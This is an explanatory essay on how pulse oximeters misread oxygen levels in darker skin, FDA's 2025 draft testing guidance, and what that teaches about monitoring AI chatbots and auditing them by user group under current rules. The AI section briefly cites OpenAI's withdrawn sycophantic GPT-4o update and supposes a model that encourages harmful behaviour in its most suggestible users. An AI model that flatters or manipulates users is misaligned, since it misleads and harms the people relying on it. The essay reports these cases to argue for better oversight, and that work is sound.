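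Before an error can help reveal a pattern, someone also has to draw blood, notice that the result disagrees with the oximeter, blame the oximeter, file a report and mention the patient's skin color. Suppose 2 in 1,000 falsely reassuring readings led to a blood test, staff reported one in ten of the errors those tests exposed, and one in ten reports mentioned skin color. The FDA would then receive a usable report of one error in 50,000. The first rate is close to how often doctors drew arterial blood in the veterans' hospitals, and the other two are guesses.

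A doctor who sees a discrepancy may not think of it as a fault. An oximeter with no overall bias and an ARMS of 3% is off by 5 points or more in about one reading in ten, so a device that meets its specification can still make a large error. The difference between groups appears only when someone compares many patients of each skin tone, and few doctors see enough paired readings to do that.

The undercounting of sleep apnea events that Healthcare in Europe reported in November 2026 is just as easy to overlook, because a patient whose score comes back mild or normal sees no reason to complain.

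### What 12,248 reports contained

FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024), a summary for the agency's advisory panel, counts 12,248 adverse event reports on prescription oximeters between January 2000 and October 2023. More than nine in ten described malfunctions, 539 described serious injuries and 305 deaths. FDA staff read the 681 reports that contained the word "skin" or recorded a death, and judged that 101 might involve an inaccurate reading.

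Only three of the 101 reports mentioned that the patient was African American. All three concerned deaths, and none contained enough information to tell whether the earlier readings had been within the oximeter's accuracy specification. Three others mentioned skin color, describing it as dark, light brown and light. For 85 of the 101, staff couldn't determine what might have caused the inaccuracy.

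The search probably missed some relevant reports. It would not have found a report about a Black patient who survived a falsely high reading unless the report included the word "skin". FDA also warns that a report doesn't prove the device caused the harm, and that the reports can't be used to calculate rates because nobody records how often hospitals use each device.

Still, the reports captured almost none of the problem, even if Valbuena and colleagues' estimate of 573,000 extra missed episodes in Black patients is a hundred times too high.

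Some other faults are much easier to notice. In July 2015, the manufacturer Covidien recalled 317,257 oximeters because segments could be missing from the numbers on the display. A nurse can see an incomplete digit without knowing anything about the patient's blood. The error in darker skin instead became widely known through hospital records.

### FDA's response

In 2013, FDA recommended that manufacturers include a few darkly pigmented volunteers in their studies. Its next major step was a safety notice on February 19, 2021, about two months after the widely publicized hospital study. The notice warned that oximeters could be inaccurate under some circumstances, and listed skin pigmentation as a factor alongside poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. It advised clinicians to check the label for a device's accuracy, but a label that gave only a pooled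 ARMS didn't show how the device performed in people with dark skin.

In 2022, FDA supported two hospital studies, one of adults at the University of California, San Francisco, which became EquiOx, and one of children at Stanford. That November, it convened a panel of outside advisers. The advisers concluded that existing evidence showed pulse oximeters performed worse in patients with dark skin, and that this increased the risk to those patients. They also asked for a standard way of assessing skin color and a lower maximum ARMS.

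The FDA published a discussion paper in November 2023 and took its proposal to a second panel in February 2024. The proposed study would have at least 24 participants and 480 pairs of readings, with people from the whole range of skin tones. The panel generally agreed with the approach.

A study that small could hardly have ruled out a modest gap between groups. FDA's example had six people in the lightest group and nine in the darkest. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the difference between those groups is about 2 points.

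The draft guidance that followed on January 7, 2025 recommends including more than six times as many people. MedTech Dive noted that FDA had made the draft a priority for fiscal 2024 and missed the deadline. FDA requested comments by March 10 in a Federal Register notice (2025).

### Whether manufacturers followed the 2013 text

Ferryman and colleagues examined what manufacturers had disclosed in the public summaries of oximeters' 510(k) clearances. The share of summaries that mentioned race or skin color rose from 4.1% before the 2013 recommendation to 25% from 2016 on. The recommendation may have contributed to the rise, but most of the later summaries still mentioned neither.

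A manufacturer may have tested people with dark skin even if its public summary doesn't mention them. The summary is much shorter than the full submission, which FDA can read and the public usually can't. FDA reviewed submissions and found that manufacturers provided more data on skin pigmentation after 2013, so testing may have improved more than the public summaries suggest. But if the summaries for two oximeters leave this information out, a hospital choosing between them still can't tell which manufacturer tested enough people with dark skin.

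### The 2025 draft

The FDA draft covers prescription and over-the-counter oximeters intended for medical purposes. The table lists its main recommendations for the desaturation study.

| Part of the study | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Participants | 150 or more healthy adults, none of whom helped to build the device's calibration curve |
| Pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 | 3,000 or more |
| Skin tone groups | At least 25% of participants in each of three groups: shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10 on the Monk scale |
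| Darkest group | At least half with a forehead ITA of −50° or lower |
| Sex | At least 40% men and 40% women in each skin tone group |
| Spread of saturation | At least 30% of pairs in each of three bands: 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100% |
| Overall accuracy | ARMS below 3% |
| Gap in bias between any two skin tone groups | Below 3.5 points at an SaO2 of 70–85%; below 1.5 points above 85% |
| Gap in bias for a 100-point change in ITA | The same two limits |

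In the first of the two tests of the gap, an observer matches the participant's forehead to a shade on the Monk scale. In the second, a color meter measures the skin that the light source touches, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone sorted the participants. Manufacturers have to show with 95% confidence that the device meets each limit.

The draft keeps the 3% limit on ARMS for finger clips, which the 2022 panel had suggested lowering. But it removes the looser 3.5% limit for ear clips and sensors that read reflected light. It also makes the limit harder to meet by applying it to the upper end of the confidence interval. An ARMS of 2.9% would no longer pass if the interval extended to 3.2%.

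The draft also makes it harder to discard inconvenient data by recommending that manufacturers keep every participant and every pair of readings in the analysis, even when a reading is missing or invalid, and report how many pairs were incomplete. If an oximeter often fails to give a reading in dark skin, those failures should appear in the results. However, the draft recommends excluding people with uneven skin tone on the forehead or at the sensor. This makes the measurements cleaner but could leave out people with conditions such as vitiligo, which causes pale patches.

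For oximeters already on the market, FDA recommends that manufacturers gather new data and submit them in another 510(k). If the data show that the device meets the limits on the gap, the manufacturer can state on the package that the device performs comparably across skin tones. FDA generally intends to review such submissions within 30 days if the device has not changed significantly, and it plans to publish a list of the devices that qualify.

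None of this is compulsory. A manufacturer could keep selling an older oximeter without new data, and the device would be missing from the list. The draft's sample warning states that skin tone may affect accuracy and advises concerned users to consult a health care provider. Users can't correct a reading with that information, because the size of the error varies between people and between devices.

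### Too demanding or too weak

Some object that the cost of testing 150 people could discourage improvements. A manufacturer that significantly redesigns its sensor needs a new 510(k) and would face the larger study, while a competitor that leaves an old sensor unchanged would not.

Critics have objected to using the Monk scale because it depends on an observer's judgment. FDA calls the scale subjective in its draft, but cites research in which raters usually agreed. FDA's 2024 summary listed general complaints about such methods, including differences between observers and arbitrary categories. The ITA requirement only partly addresses the problem, because up to half of the darkest group could have an ITA above −50°.

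Lipnick and colleagues objected that manufacturers could still warm volunteers' hands, which might hide an error that appears when blood flow is poor.

EXAKT's results suggest that the limit on the gap may also be too generous. Suppose an oximeter has no bias in light skin and a bias of 1 point in dark skin, with an SD of 2 points in both. At a true saturation of 88%, it would show 92% or more for 2.3% of light-skinned patients and 6.7% of dark-skinned patients. The miss rate is almost three times as high for dark-skinned patients, although the gap in bias is within the 1.5-point limit.

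Because the manufacturer must show with the required confidence that the gap is below 1.5 points, the limit is stricter than it looks, at least in a small study. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and each group has 38 people, the observed gap must be less than about 0.6 points to pass. An oximeter with a true gap of 1 point would pass only about one time in five. With 150 people in each group, it would pass more than half the time, because a larger study estimates the gap more precisely. If regulators consider a 1-point gap dangerous, they therefore have to lower the limit rather than require a larger study.

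A limit on missed cases would address the danger more directly, but testing against it would require many readings close to the threshold at which doctors act, and regulators would have to choose that threshold. A gap in bias is easier to measure, which is a reasonable argument for limiting that instead, provided the limit is low enough.

### An unfinished rule and new devices

FDA has not yet finalized the draft oximeter guidance, and its web page is labeled "Not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the guidance as "under construction", separately from the two lists of guidance that the agency hoped to publish that year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalizing it had become a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means FDA will publish it by the end of September 2027 if resources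 permit.

ISO published a new edition of the international standard in April 2026. Besides adding rules on participants and skin tone, it lowers the maximum ARMS and requires manufacturers to disclose more. Most 510(k) submissions cite the standard, so the new edition may affect new oximeters before FDA finishes its guidance.

Manufacturers have begun to advertise performance across skin tones. 3BL Media's *Medtronic receives FDA clearance for Nellcor™ pulse*, a company press release from June 2026, announces a processor that uses characteristics of the patient's signal and the sensor to interpret the light. According to Medtronic, its clinical studies included the full range of skin tones. The announcement doesn't report the device's error for any group, so a reader can't judge how much the new processor helps.

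Philips, whose sensor FDA cleared in July, claims that accuracy differed by less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin at saturations of 85 to 100%, according to Pennic's report. If that figure refers to bias, it is well within the limit in FDA's draft, but if it refers to ARMS, it could hide a larger difference in bias. The range also leaves out saturations below 85%, where earlier studies found the largest errors, and the report doesn't state how many volunteers had dark skin.

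### What AI developers can see after release

An oximeter's manufacturer usually has neither the readings from a hospital's patients nor the blood samples needed to check them. In 1995, nobody could go back and search readings that a nurse had only glanced at on a screen. An AI developer, however, may have the complete text of a conversation, including the user's response to the answer. When someone discovers a new kind of failure, the developer can search past conversations for other examples, as far as its privacy rules allow.

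In December 2024, Anthropic described one such method, a system called Clio that uses a model to summarize conversations and group similar ones. Staff can then look for patterns without reading individual messages. Clio found harmful requests that Anthropic's ordinary detection had missed because the user was asking for a translation. This suggests that monitoring can reveal problems specific to a language, and the language of a conversation is relatively easy to identify from the text.

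Developers can also fix a problem quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, whereas Covidien had to correct the display on more than 300,000 physical devices.

Fast updates, however, make it harder to gather evidence about any one version. An oximeter in its fifth year on a hospital ward normally works as it did when the FDA cleared it, so evidence about that model accumulates. A chatbot may have a new model or new system instructions every few months. By the time researchers have collected enough conversations from a small group to find a problem, the version they studied may have been replaced, and they can't assume that its successor either has or lacks the same fault.

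### Harm that leaves no complaint

The conversation logs still lack a reference standard. If a model confidently gives someone the wrong dose, the user may thank it and leave. This looks much like a success to a developer, just as an oximeter reading of 94% makes a patient look healthy.

Much of the harm also happens outside the chat. A person might stop taking a medicine, miss a deadline for appealing an eviction or withdraw from friends. The developer learns about it only if a relative, doctor or lawyer connects the harm to the chat, or if the user returns and mentions it, which those harmed most may be least able to do.

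Complaints can give a misleading picture of which group fares worst. The table shows an invented case in which people writing in a second language are less likely to notice an error or know how to report it.

| | First-language users | Second-language users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| Share of failures reported | 10% | 1% |
| Complaints | 10 | 5 |

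The second group has five times as many failures as the first but half as many complaints. A developer that used complaints to decide where to look would therefore concentrate on the first group, which needs less help.

Automated monitoring doesn't depend on complaints, but a detector can make errors on a dialect, just as a model grader can. Developers also often don't know a user's age, race or disability, so they can't calculate failure rates for groups defined by those traits.

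For some products, the developer can't see the conversations. Businesses may have agreements that prevent the developer from keeping their data. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer then learns about failures much as an oximeter manufacturer does, from the people who choose to report them.

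In the desaturation study, researchers draw blood on a schedule, whether or not the reading looks suspicious, so they can detect errors that would go unnoticed in ordinary use. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to review a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about, with enough from each group and with reviewers who know the language. Developers could also contact a random sample of consenting users some weeks later, including people who had stopped using the product, and ask what they did with the advice. Some people would not reply, but the sample would not be limited to those who had decided to complain.

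### What current rules ask about user groups

Several laws and voluntary agreements require or encourage AI testing, but few call for results by user group. The main examples are the European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice, FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, laws in New York City and California, and a White House agreement with AI companies.

| Rule | Legal force | What it asks about groups |
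|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, though the European Commission proposed a delay | Representative data; performance for specific groups where appropriate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | No results by user group |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary | No results by user group |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing in the reported terms |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Not binding, even when final | Results for patient subgroups |
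| California companion chatbot law | Binding | Protections for minors and for users at risk of suicide |
| New York City hiring-tool law | Binding | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity |

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems come closest to addressing subgroup failures. They cover AI used in hiring, education and many medical devices. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's performance for specific persons or groups "when appropriate".

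But the Act sets no minimum number of cases for a group and no maximum gap between groups. A provider could argue that a breakdown wasn't appropriate, or publish one based on very few people. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

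The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on performance after release, rather than just wait for complaints. They must report a serious incident once they establish a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so a harm that nobody connects with the system will not trigger a report.

Wide use alone doesn't make an ordinary chatbot a high-risk system under the EU AI Act. The model behind it comes under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risks partly by their scale, so a failure that seriously harms a small group might not count as a systemic risk.

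Developers can use the general-purpose code to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that learned to encourage harmful behavior in the most suggestible 2% of its users might not fit that description. Developers must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they could choose to examine such a failure. But the code doesn't require a breakdown by user group.

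In the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The reported terms don't mention user groups. An auditor with access to a developer's test results could calculate unpublished rates by language, but might not unless the standards or the contract require it.

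FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in the same month as the oximeter draft, is more specific. It recommends test data that represent the intended patients and separate results for subgroups, such as by sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also discusses monitoring a device's performance after release. As Taylor reported, finalizing this guidance is among FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. The draft on AI-enabled devices applies only to medical devices, so it doesn't cover a general chatbot, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

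California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and adds protections for users they know to be minors. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This number includes only the cases the chatbot caught. If the chatbot missed half of the users in danger, the total would be lower, and a regulator might conclude that fewer users had been in danger.

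New York City's law, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires an independent audit of software that substantially assists or replaces decisions about hiring and promotion. For software that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If the software selects 40% of applicants in the most successful group and 20% in another, the second group's ratio is 0.5. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including those for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law doesn't require audits by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software.

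The city's rules also let auditors leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. But a percentage is a poor way to decide whether a group is large enough to analyze. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate. In an audit of 500, the auditor would have to include a group of 12, although a ratio based on so few people is very imprecise.

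Officials enforcing the rules on hiring tools have received few complaints, as happened with oximeters. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints about the tools in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one possible violation, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Rejected applicants often don't know that software scored them, and they can't see how it scored anyone else.
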